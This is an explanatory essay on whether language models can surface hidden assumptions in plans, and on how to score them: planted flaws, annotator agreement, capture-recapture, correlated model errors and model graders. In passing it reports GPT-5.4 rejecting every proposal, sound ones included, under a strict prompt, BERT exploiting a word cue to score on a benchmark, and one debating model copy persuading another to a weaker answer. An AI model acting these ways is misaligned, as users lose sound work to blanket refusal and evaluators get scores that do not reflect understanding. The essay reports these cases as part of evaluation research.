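# Can language models reliably surface hidden assumptions in strategic arguments and plans?

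## What a hidden assumption is

A hidden assumption is an unstated claim that an argument or plan needs, or that its author relied on. Philosophers have written about such claims since Aristotle, and military planners and intelligence analysts have routines for finding them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now read a long policy document in seconds and list the premises behind it. How much to trust such a list depends partly on which kind of claim the reader is looking for.

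The following plan, invented for illustration, is about as short as a strategic document can be:

> The government should require a licence for every AI training run above a set compute threshold. The regulator will test each model from a licensed run, and so will catch dangerous models before release.

"Compute" is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The plan reads as if it were complete, but its conclusion depends on at least five claims that appear nowhere in it:

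- Danger tracks training compute. If a model trained below the threshold can do serious harm, its developer never has to apply for a licence.
- The regulator can detect training runs. A developer who trains in secret escapes the test.
- Tests reveal danger. Otherwise a dangerous model passes and goes on sale with a licence.
- The regulator can act in time. A test that takes six months is no help if the developer may release after three.
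- Developers do not move abroad, where the licence does not apply.

Other readers would add to the list. One easily missed claim is that the harm comes after release, not while the developer is still using the model in-house.

### Enthymemes

An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or its conclusion unstated. Burke (1985) gives an example in *Unstated Premises*: this wine can't be Port, because if it were, it would be sweet. The listener supplies the missing premise that the wine is not sweet. Burke uses the philosopher Robert Ennis's term "gap-filler" for this premise, because it closes the gap between what the speaker said and the conclusion. The listener may also supply the claim that Port is sweet, which Ennis calls a "back-up" because it supports a stated premise. *The Problem of Missing Premisses* adds a third type from Ennis's work, the presupposition, without which a stated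 premise would make no sense.

The licensing plan has all of these. "Tests reveal danger" is a gap-filler, because it connects testing models to catching the dangerous ones. "The regulator can detect training runs" is a back-up for the stated claim that the regulator will test each model from a run above the threshold. "A training run has a measurable amount of compute" is a presupposition. Burke sets back-ups aside and studies only gap-fillers, which is reasonable in a paper on logic. A reviewer of plans can't ignore back-ups, because the licensing plan would fail if the regulator couldn't detect training runs, just as it would if the tests didn't reveal danger.

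### Needed and used assumptions

In a 1982 article, "Identifying Implicit Assumptions", Ennis also distinguished needed assumptions from used assumptions, a distinction that Burke quotes and largely accepts. Needed assumptions are propositions that the argument requires to be a good one. Used assumptions are unstated reasons that the arguer relied on, consciously or not.

Whoever wrote the licensing plan may have assumed that a few large companies train all the dangerous models. That would explain the choice of a compute threshold, so it is a fair guess at a used assumption. But the plan does not need it, because licensing would work just as well if universities trained some of the dangerous models, provided that their runs also exceeded the threshold and the regulator could see them. The plan may, however, need the claim that developers will not move abroad, which its writer may never have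 considered.

Showing that an author used an assumption takes different evidence from showing that the plan needs it. Ennis treats a used assumption as an explanatory hypothesis, in which the reader attributes to the author whatever belief best explains the author's words in their context. An interview or an early draft could confirm that hypothesis. No interview could show that a plan needs a claim, because that depends on how the plan's parts fit together. Anyone who marks a list of assumptions right or wrong therefore has to decide first whether to look for used or needed assumptions.

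Burke also describes a much larger class, which contains everything that must be true for the inference to be justified. It has infinitely many members, most of them useless, such as the proposition that at least one inference exists. The textbook author Michael Scriven searched this class for its least plausible members. His main example, from 1976, is an argument that a gay man is open to blackmail and so should not hold a post that requires security clearance. Scriven considers the obvious link, that gay men are prone to blackmail, too trivial to mention, and points out that the argument also depends on the man's sexuality not already being public. Burke thinks this is a good way to criticise an inference but would not call the results missing premises. People who review plans mostly work in Scriven's way, and the list above was made that way.

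### Necessary and sufficient premises

A missing premise is necessary if the argument fails without it, and sufficient if adding it makes the conclusion follow. Plumer's *Necessary Assumptions* illustrates the difference with questions from the Law School Admission Test. One question describes a railroad that runs both commuter and freight trains and serves neither group of customers well, and concludes that a railroad must choose one market to succeed as a business. The missing premise is that a railroad that serves its customers badly will not succeed, which Plumer counts as both necessary and sufficient. The broader premise that no business succeeds if it serves its customers badly would also be sufficient, but it isn't necessary because the argument is only about railroads.

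A premise can also be necessary without being sufficient. Another of Plumer's questions concerns identical twins, only one of whom has schizophrenia. Certain areas of the affected twin's brain are smaller, and the passage concludes that brain damage causes the disease. For the argument to work, the smaller size must not result from the disease or its treatment. Even then, the conclusion is not proven, because something else might cause both. Most premises of the licensing plan are like this, since each rules out only one of the ways the plan could fail.

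Not everyone agrees that arguments have necessary assumptions. Stephen Norris and Ennis, in a book that Plumer quotes, advise test writers not to ask for them because "no significant assumptions are logically necessarily made." Burke's observation that infinitely many sets of premises would repair any invalid inference gives this view some support. Plumer answers, for the railroad example, that every sensible repair implies the same core claim. That seems right for a short, tightly worded passage, but less clearly right for a policy, where somebody could reply that even if the tests miss a danger, the developer's own application might disclose it. For a plan, then, "necessary" has to mean necessary to the plan as its author wrote it, and even then two competent reviewers may list different assumptions.

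### The negation test

Under Plumer's criterion, an assumption is necessary if the rest of the argument could not be fully cogent were the assumption false. To apply this criterion, the reader supposes that the assumption is false, keeps every stated premise, and asks whether the conclusion still follows.

The plan needs the assumption that tests reveal danger. If they do not, the government can still issue licences and the regulator can still test every model from a licensed run, but a dangerous model can pass and the developer can release it. Every stated premise is then true, yet the conclusion is false. The plan does not depend on the claim that only large companies train dangerous models. If a university also trains one, and the run exceeds the threshold, the regulator tests that model like any other.

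A reviewer who words an assumption too strongly will find it easy to refute, but will have refuted something the plan did not need. For example, "tests reveal every danger" is false if tests miss even one, yet a plan to catch most dangerous models could still succeed.

The test is also too broad. Any necessary truth passes it, as does the claim that at least one good argument exists. Plumer therefore excludes general presuppositions of rationality and anything that a single stated premise or the conclusion already implies. The second exclusion suits reasoning exams but is too strict for reviewing plans. It would arguably rule out the assumption that regulators will detect training runs, because the plan states that they will test the models, and they can't test models from runs they don't detect.

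### The premise that repairs any argument

Let P stand for everything the licensing plan states in its support, and C for its conclusion. Then the following argument is valid:

- P.
- If P, then C.
- Therefore C.

The same addition, "if P, then C", works for every argument, even absurd ones. Burke calls it the "reiterative" candidate because it only repeats the arguer's claim that the conclusion follows from the premises. It is also the weakest premise that makes the argument valid. If P and some other addition A together entail C, then A alone entails "if P, then C". A claim cannot be less plausible than something that entails it, at least once the reader has noticed the entailment. The rule of choosing the most plausible gap-filler can therefore never justify choosing a more informative one.

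The reiterative premise, "if P, then C", even passes the negation test, since it is false only when P is true and C is false, and in that case the plan has failed. But a legislator who reads "if the government adopts this licensing scheme, the regulator will catch dangerous models" learns nothing about compute, detection or testing. Burke argues that evaluating this premise is never easier than evaluating the original inference. A computer program could produce such a premise for any text by filling in a template, so the fact that a premise makes an argument valid is, alone, poor evidence that a reader, human or machine, has found anything.

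Logicians have proposed rules to exclude the reiterative premise. David Hitchcock required that a missing premise be testable, and Burke replied that the reiterative premise is as testable as the inference it repairs. Thomas Schwartz preferred the more general of two equally plausible candidates. Burke objected that a general claim is easier to attack, and that the narrower claim may still be true when the general one is refuted. In the licensing plan, the general claim that "danger depends only on compute" is surely false, but the plan requires only the narrower claim that few models below the threshold are dangerous enough to matter.

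Burke advises adding a missing premise only when the reader accepts it, and otherwise criticising the inference directly. Miller, in *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions*, is wary of adding missing premises in general, and attributes the urge to rescue invalid arguments this way to a fondness for deductive validity. Both warnings concern attributing premises to an argument, whereas a planner lists assumptions to find out where the plan might fail.

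### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for this purpose while helping the US Army with its long-range planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. In this method, an assumption is important if its failure would force the organisation to change much of what it does or plans. It is vulnerable if a plausible event would make it fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaces "important" with "load-bearing", which is better because the ordinary sense of "important" misleads. The Army attached great importance to fighting alongside allies, but the assumption that it would do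 so was not load-bearing, because its doctrine would have stayed the same without them.

In this method, planners first identify the plan's assumptions and then pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. For each of these, they define signposts, which are events that would warn of a failure, shaping actions, which make failure less likely, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it happens. In the licensing plan, the claim that danger tracks compute is load-bearing, and one dangerous model trained with little compute would disprove it. Finding such a model in a laboratory would be a signpost. A legal power to license models by what they can do, whatever their compute, would be a hedge. The government could also try to agree on common rules with other countries, a shaping action that would make developers less likely to move abroad.

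Dewar and colleagues tried the method on a draft Army doctrine for the following 15 years. With the drafters' help, they identified 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They print nine as examples, and judged in retrospect that only the implicit ones among these were arguably important. This is one case, judged by the method's own developers, but it suggests why unstated assumptions are worth the effort of finding. Some of the implicit assumptions had gone unrecognised, such as the assumption that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons. The team called others suppressed, such as the assumption that the Army would still exist as a separate service. To establish that the doctrine relied on an implicit assumption, they had to accumulate evidence from the documents, including the absence of any discussion of what to do if the assumption failed.

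Dewar gives several reasons why assumptions stay hidden. Any significant plan has dozens or hundreds of them, and most are harmless, such as the assumption that the sun will rise, so a dangerous one is easy to overlook. Planning also creates new assumptions, as when a new strategy turns out to depend on stable interest rates. Old ones become part of an organisation's routines, and people stop thinking to question them. In 2000, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume an endless economic boom. The planner was surprised to hear this called an assumption. The downturn came before the company had fully considered the possibility.

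Dewar reports that a typical application of the method finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, but concedes that nobody can directly count the surprises it has prevented.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure. The key assumptions check is one of several "structured analytic techniques", which are step-by-step methods for making an analyst's reasoning visible. The CIA manual *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends such techniques as a help against incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. The check takes an analyst or a small team an hour or two and has four steps:

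1. Write down the current judgement on the question where everyone can see it.
2. List all the premises, stated and unstated, that have to be true for that judgement to hold.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true, and whether it would be true in all circumstances.
4. Cut the list down to the premises that the judgement cannot do without, and work out what conditions or new information would undermine them.

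The last step is similar to the negation test. Analysts also ask whether a premise that was once true has become less true, which is a good question to ask about any plan that writes a fixed compute threshold into law.

It is uncertain how well the check works. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that the agencies did not routinely measure how such techniques affected the quality of analysis. In the report's own small sample of intelligence publications, those that used the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes. That may be because of the techniques, or because more careful analysts chose to use them. The earlier experiments reviewed in the report had mixed results and mostly concerned other techniques. Studies of the devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group, found that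 the practice sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held. None of this evidence shows what share of real assumptions a human team finds, which one would want to know before comparing a language model with human analysts.

### What different documents leave out

Different kinds of strategic document tend to leave different things unsaid. A policy proposal usually describes a rule and its intended effect but omits the staff who must enforce the rule and the firms that will change their behaviour to avoid it. Military plans have similar gaps, and an article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, warns of planners who discover only during an operation that partner forces cannot keep going or that the logistics do not work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Its evidence comes from tests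 and analysis, so it is likely to leave unstated the assumptions that the tests resemble real use and that its list of hazards is complete. A scenario is a story, so it can move from one event to the next without arguing that the second follows from the first. A scenario in which AI transforms the economy by a certain year may never mention electricity supply or the possibility that governments intervene. Dewar adds that scenarios from outside consultants, even well-researched ones, often fail to cover all of an organisation's planning problems.

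### Four different tasks

"Find the hidden assumptions" can mean at least four things, and the licensing plan shows how they differ. One is stating a missing premise, which means writing down a claim the plan depends on but leaves out, such as that models below the threshold are rarely dangerous. A person can state this premise without doubting it.

An objection is a reason against the plan, and it can be a good one without exposing a hidden assumption. For example, "Licences will slow down medical research" doesn't expose an assumption behind the claim that the regulator will catch dangerous models. "Developers can make a small model dangerous by training it on the answers of a large one" does, because it challenges the premise about compute. When a doubt like this undermines part of a safety case, engineers call it a defeater.

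Ranking assumptions by importance requires a view of the whole plan. A reviewer might list forty true and relevant assumptions but put an important one about compute thirty-first, below one about the cost of office space. For forecasters, the most important assumptions are often cruxes, which are sub-questions that people disagree on and whose answers could change the conclusion.

Judging whether an assumption is true requires evidence from outside the document. A reader can deduce that the licensing plan needs tests that reveal danger, but only experience with such tests can show whether they do. Judging a claim can also interfere with the other tasks, because a reader who finds it obvious may never think to list it, as happened to the head of planning in 2000. A group can also surface the right possibility and then wrongly reject it. Dewar's book opens with American officers who met in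 1940 to identify events that might lead to war. One suggested a Japanese air attack on a Navy base in Hawaii, and the others dismissed it out of hand.

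## How reliability can be measured without an answer key

There is no complete list of a plan's hidden assumptions to consult, so researchers measuring how well a language model finds them have to create a substitute for an answer key. The model's score then depends partly on that substitute.

### Recall and precision

Suppose a group of experts studies the licensing plan and agrees on 12 hidden assumptions. A model reads the same plan and lists 20, nine of which match the experts'. The experts then review the other 11, accepting four as real assumptions they had overlooked and rejecting seven as trivial, irrelevant or already stated in the plan.

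Recall is the share of the real assumptions that a reviewer finds, here 9/12, or 75%. Precision is the share of the listed assumptions that are real and relevant, here 13/20, or 65%. Either number means little alone, because a model could raise its recall by listing a hundred items or reach perfect precision by listing a single safe one.

The four extra items also show that the experts' list was incomplete. There are now 16 known assumptions, of which the model found 13 (81%) and the experts 12 (75%). If the researcher had marked every unmatched item wrong without showing it to the experts, the model's precision would have been 9/20, or 45%. Marking this way penalises a model for finding assumptions that the experts missed.

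### Stability, ranking and pressure from the user

A model can list different assumptions each time it reads the same plan. If two runs produce 20 assumptions each and share 14, a user who sees only one list misses six on the other. Forecasting researchers study a similar disagreement between rollouts, the complete responses that a model generates from one prompt.

Rewording the request can also change the result. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and asked AI systems to review them. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when the prompt only asked for a referee report, and 61% when the prompt gave detailed instructions on what to check.

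Ranking should be scored separately, because recall doesn't depend on the order of the list. Suppose three of the experts' 12 assumptions are load-bearing, and the model lists them second, fifth and seventeenth. All three count toward its recall, but an official who reads only the first ten items sees two of them. One remedy is to measure recall of the load-bearing assumptions within the first ten items.

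Finally, the model's list of assumptions should not depend on what the user seems to want to hear. A researcher can test this by submitting the plan twice, once with a note that the user wrote it and is about to present it to a minister, and once with a note that a rival wrote it. The plan depends on the same assumptions in both cases, so any consistent difference between the lists is a fault.

### Agreement between annotators

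The most direct way to make an answer key is to have people read a text and mark its unstated assumptions. If they disagree, a model's score depends on whose marks the researcher uses.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) measured this disagreement while developing instructions for annotators. Three linguistics students read four sets of about 40 tweets on Covid-19 and immigration, and decided whether each tweet contained an argument with a missing premise or conclusion. The paper reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

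On the first set, the students agreed barely more than they would have by chance (alpha 0.018). For the second set, they also had to write out each argument as premises and a conclusion, and agreement rose. Before the third set, Pastor and Oostdijk defined much more precisely which topics counted, and alpha reached 0.454. It fell to 0.310 on the fourth set, which they attribute to one student whose work deteriorated in streaks. In the main study, five trained annotators labeled 1,482 tweets, with at least three annotators per tweet, and alpha was 0.516. When they also had to say whether a premise or the conclusion was missing, alpha was 0.453 and ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, depending mostly on who was annotating.

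Even the strict version of the task therefore produced only moderate agreement. Its rules allowed one missing proposition per tweet, apart from common-sense premises, and that proposition had to express a stance on one of the two topics. A rule like that would exclude much of what a reviewer of plans looks for, such as the neutral factual claim that the regulator can detect training runs.

These figures also measure only whether people saw a gap, and people who see the same gap may fill it differently. For one tweet about criminal gangs and immigration, two annotators gave different but adequate reconstructions and a third saw no enthymeme. In an earlier dataset that Pastor and Oostdijk describe, annotators wrote the premises linking pairs of claims, and their wordings overlapped by 32%. *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019) notes that those annotators had no further instructions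 and the number of premises they supplied also varied a good deal.

A template does not ensure good annotations. *Annotating Implicit Reasoning in Arguments with Causal Links* (2021) had annotators express the reasoning missing from tweets as a causal link. Three experts then checked 100 of the results and judged only 45 to be of high quality. The experts' agreement on the quality scores, measured by alpha, was 0.44. The tweets averaged 29 tokens (words or parts of words), so annotators of a forty-page strategy would probably agree less, unless they also worked to a narrow definition.

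### Planted and annotated flaws

Researchers can avoid some of this disagreement by using texts whose flaws they already know. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of correct and flawed reasoning, and made the flawed solutions in several ways:

- For mathematics and related subjects, GPT-4 inserted errors into solutions by experts, and the researchers checked and revised the results.
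- For graduate-level science, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions. Experts rewrote most of them to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-specialist.
- For medicine, the team chose exam questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and two clinicians criticised its answers.
- For programming, GPT-4 added a bug to working code and wrote arguments for and against each program. Two programmers looked for faults in the arguments.
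- For law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, experts marked each sentence of arguments written by models.

Experts often disagreed here too. In the law, surgery and Lojban arguments, 890 of 4,843 sentences were labelled "ambiguous" because one reviewer objected and the others did not. The team set aside 97 of 319 medical questions because neither clinician had reached the official answer.

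The 2025 version tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and two Claude Sonnet models. A later version by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. Each model had to decide whether a solution was sound and, if not, identify the error. The table shows the best model's score on some of the tasks. F1 combines precision and recall. The other two columns show how often the model and the comparison identified the right error in flawed texts.

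| Material | Telling sound from flawed (F1) | Naming the flaw | Comparison for naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.34 (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.79 (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.60 (human expert) |
| Arguments about code that reach the right verdict by faulty reasoning | not tested | 0.40 | 0.26 (human expert) |

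The last row is the closest to reviewing a plan, because a plan can reach a sensible conclusion from a bad premise. Both models and people did much worse there. Noticing that a solution is flawed is a different skill from identifying the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the flaw.

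Newer models still miss many planted errors. In the experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Misrepresented citations in astrophysics were the hardest to find. A system that always opened the cited paper caught 47% of them, and no other system caught more than 27%. Many hidden assumptions may be similarly hard to find because the reader needs knowledge about the world that is not in the text. Scores also vary greatly with the system and the kind of error. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested reviewer systems on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system, which was built on a small model, reported 27% of the alterations.

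All these tests plant something false in a text, but a hidden assumption is something the text leaves out. A closer test would delete a stated premise and check whether the model restores it. Pastor and Oostdijk object that deletion doesn't produce a natural enthymeme. The text's author wrote the rest with the premise in place, so what remains may still contain clues to what is missing.

### Expert panels and later events

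A panel of experts can review a real document with nothing planted in it, but different experts notice different things. Experts can also rate a model's objections one at a time or review a developer's safety case, and later sections describe studies of both.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, analysed an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. Only 34% of the criticisms from one committee also came from the other, and 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. A language model checked the criticisms that could be tested against the papers and judged that the papers clearly refuted 18% of them. An expert's list of problems is therefore likely to be incomplete and to contain some mistakes. In *PRISM* (2026), the best AI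 reviewer found 64% of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers, so a model can also outperform humans at this task.

Later events sometimes reveal which assumption was wrong. *Tampered ML* (2026) mentions the SPOT benchmark, which Son and colleagues built from published papers that had errata or retractions. For the licensing plan, the equivalent would be to wait until a small model caused serious harm. But a weak assumption can hold by luck, and then events never expose it. The outcome may also be in a model's training data. Zubeldia and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by choosing papers that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

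### Estimating what everyone missed

Capture-recapture can estimate how many assumptions nobody listed. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and software engineers use it in inspections, where several people separately list the defects in the same code or document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that if most defects appear on only one inspector's list, many others probably remain, while a large overlap between lists suggests that the inspectors have found most of the defects.

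Take two reviewers of the licensing plan, one of whom finds 12 assumptions and the other 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all assumptions, then 10 is half of the total, and the total is 20. In general,

total ≈ (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different assumptions, so the estimate is that both missed four.

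The estimate is rough with numbers this small. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which used the method to count betting markets of a certain type, gives a version that corrects for small samples and a formula for the error. The corrected estimate here is (13 × 11)/7 − 1, or about 19.4, with a 95% interval from 14 to 25. The reviewers have already found 16, so they may have missed anywhere from none to nine. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors.

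A larger problem is that the formula treats all assumptions as equally easy to find, and the reviewers as independent. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) states the independence assumption explicitly. But some assumptions are obvious and others obscure. Suppose a plan has 20 assumptions, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of ten obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of ten obscure ones. Each reviewer finds 9 + 1 = 10 on average, and the expected overlap is 10 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.1² = 8.2, so the formula gives 100/8.2, or about 12. The reviewers have found about 12 between them, so by this estimate they have found nearly everything, when they have missed about eight.

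The formula underestimates the number of assumptions when reviewers share blind spots. If pᵢ is each reviewer's chance of finding assumption i, the estimate tends towards (Σpᵢ)²/Σpᵢ², which can't exceed the true number and equals it only when every pᵢ is the same. An assumption that no reviewer would think of has pᵢ = 0 and drops out of both sums. Engineers have therefore developed variants, which *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts by whether they let defects differ in visibility and inspectors differ in skill. These variants help with obscure assumptions but can't count those that no reviewer would find.

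Liu and colleagues applied a variant designed for many reviewers to the NeurIPS data and estimated that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that further reviewers from the same pool would eventually raise. One reviewer's share of all existing issues can only be smaller.

### Correlated errors between models

Using several language models as the independent reviewers costs little, but they often make the same mistakes, even when they come from competing companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language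 Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong on a legal question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

More recent models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Under a standard formula, n judges with average error correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these three are equivalent to about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated that nine somewhat older models were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their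 errors were independent.

In these experiments, models chose from a few fixed answers. Searching a document is more open-ended, and the overlap there seems to be smaller. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which planted errors different reviewer systems caught, and found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. The correlation between two of the best systems was 0.27, and there was almost none on errors in citations and numbers.

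This experiment also allows a rough check on capture-recapture, because the number of planted errors is known. The two systems found 71% and 61% of the 177 errors in the astrophysics papers. With a correlation of 0.27, about 87 errors would appear on both lists, and the formula would give an estimated total of about 155, which is 12% too low but tolerable. The underestimate could well be larger for hidden assumptions, where models may share more blind spots than they do for wrong digits and signs.

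The best way to use several models is probably to combine their lists of assumptions and have a person sort the result. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions. A vote on assumptions would likewise tend to discard any that only one model noticed.

### Sound plans as controls

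A test of whether models can find flaws should also include sound plans, because a model that calls everything flawed will catch every flaw. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, whose reviewers had rated each paper's methods as sound or weak. With an ordinary prompt, the models on average approved 74% of the weak proposals and 92% of the sound ones. When the prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved 20% of the weak proposals but only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so it would have scored 100% on a test that contained only weak ones.

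Zubeldia and colleagues, who also had each system review clean copies of the papers, found a milder form of the problem. A short prompt that named four types of error raised GPT-5.5's detection rate in astrophysics from 61% to 69%, but the share of the model's criticisms of the clean copies that were clearly false roughly doubled, from 9% to 17%.

Every plan has assumptions, so a control for this task has to be a plan that lacks a particular hidden assumption. One could rewrite the licensing plan to also cover any model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it, so that the plan no longer depends on developers staying. A language model that lists "developers will not move abroad" for both versions is probably reciting a stock objection to regulation. *Tampered ML* uses a similar design, in which a model sees an original experiment and a version with a deliberate flaw and has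 to choose the sounder one, so a general tendency to criticise doesn't help.

### Models as graders

A grader has to decide whether "the evaluations are informative" on a model's list matches "tests reveal danger" on the experts' list. Researchers usually give this job to another language model because there are thousands of answers to mark. A lenient grader will match vague items to specific ones and inflate recall. FindTheFlaws used a Claude model to judge whether each answer, including answers from Claude models, named the same error as the expert. Recchia and colleagues warn that this judge may have favored certain styles of explanation.

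Kim and colleagues show how a grader's mistakes distort scores when it marks answers from its own knowledge. If the grader and the tested model would give the same wrong answer, the grader marks it correct. This inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader. A model that is better than the grader loses marks wherever it is right and the grader is wrong.

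Giving the grader an expert's answer removes much of this problem for items that match, but the grader still has to judge on its own whether each unmatched assumption is real. In the worked case, the reported precision would be 45% if the grader shared the experts' blind spots and rejected all 11 unmatched items, and 100% if it accepted anything plausible.

Zubeldia and colleagues had models from three companies decide together whether a review had caught each planted error, and the three agreed unanimously 94% of the time. Such agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never have been wrong. Using a different type of grader may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the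 confident errors of a specialised grading model.

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking graders against a small set of examples with trusted answers, to learn how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, humans checked the graders on only one paper. For hidden assumptions, human checkers should spend most of their time on the unmatched items, because any real assumption the experts overlooked will be among them.

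## Supplying the missing premise in a short argument

Argument mining is the use of software to find and analyse arguments in text. Most of the field deals with what a text states, such as which sentences are claims and which reasons support them. To study what a text leaves out, researchers usually give a model one of three tasks:

- choose the missing premise from two candidates
- write the missing premise
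- rebuild the whole argument as a list of premises, stated and unstated, with a conclusion.

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but they reveal much of the answer. For the licensing plan, a question might offer "tests reveal danger" and "tests miss danger". Almost any reader would pick the right one, because the question's writer has already noticed that the plan depends on the quality of the tests.

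### Choosing between two candidates

The best-known choice test is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, the subject of a research competition in 2018. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues built it from readers' comments on New York Times debates and described it in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017). Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants. "Warrant" is the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's word for whatever connects a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that declawing a cat should be illegal, and the reason is that cats need their claws for defence and instinct. The right warrant is "most house cats face enemies". The wrong one, "most house cats don't face enemies", would make the same reason support the opposite claim.

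Crowdworkers first wrote the wrong warrant, an assumption that would make a commenter's reason support the opposite claim. They then changed it as little as possible so that the reason supported the original claim. Other workers checked the results. The process produced 1,970 items from 5,000 comments. It works only when the argument leaves out a single piece of common knowledge whose reversal would reverse the conclusion, and workers could mark a reason as having no plausible alternative warrant. Habernal and colleagues constrained the writing this way because an earlier team had let annotators write missing premises freely, and the answers varied too much for more than a preliminary analysis.

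The quickest way to reverse a sentence is to add or remove "not", so the word's presence helped predict the right answer. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao showed that models were exploiting this pattern. BERT, a language model from Google, had reached 77% on the task, three points below the average untrained person. But when only one of the two candidate warrants contained "not", picking that one was right 61% of the time, and BERT scored far above chance even when it saw the warrants without the reason or the claim. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that no word favoured either answer, and accuracy fell to chance.

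Anyone who runs a choice test should therefore also run it with the argument removed. If the model still scores well above 50%, its score on the full test doesn't show that it understood the argument. The problem is worst for models trained on the test's examples, because training teaches them which words go with right answers. A model that is only prompted has less chance to learn such cues, but it may have seen the items before, since the dataset has been public for years.

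In *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested whether two copies of a model choose better than one. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the 444 test items and reran two older systems. In one version of the debate, each copy defended the warrant it found more convincing, and the debate ended as soon as the copies agreed. In the other, the researchers assigned one warrant to each copy. The copies either took turns or wrote at the same time.

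| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2018 competition | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa (an improved BERT), trained on the task | 0.756 |
| One GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 |
| Debate, own choice, taking turns | 0.869 |
| Debate, own choice, writing at the same time | 0.845 |
| Debate, assigned sides, taking turns | 0.698 |
| Debate, assigned sides, writing at the same time | 0.721 |

The best debate corrected 49 of the single model's mistakes and introduced 15 new ones. Ku and colleagues credit the gain to the exchange of arguments, and point out that more rounds made no difference. But they did not compare debate with a majority vote among several separate answers, which might have achieved some of the same gain. Debates with assigned sides did worse than no debate. In one log, a copy told to defend the weaker warrant persuaded the other copy to accept it. The scoring probably also lowered their results,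 because a debate without agreement after ten rounds counted as wrong and copies with assigned sides always began by disagreeing.

Some of the remaining errors may be due to the answer key. Ku and colleagues print one item with the claim "Young people's votes matter" and the reason "All votes matter". The candidates for the missing premise are "Many young people vote" and "Many young people don't vote". The first makes the claim a remark about young people who already vote, and the second makes it an appeal to those who don't. The argument needs neither, because the reason already implies the claim. At best, the key shows which candidate the commenter probably had in mind.

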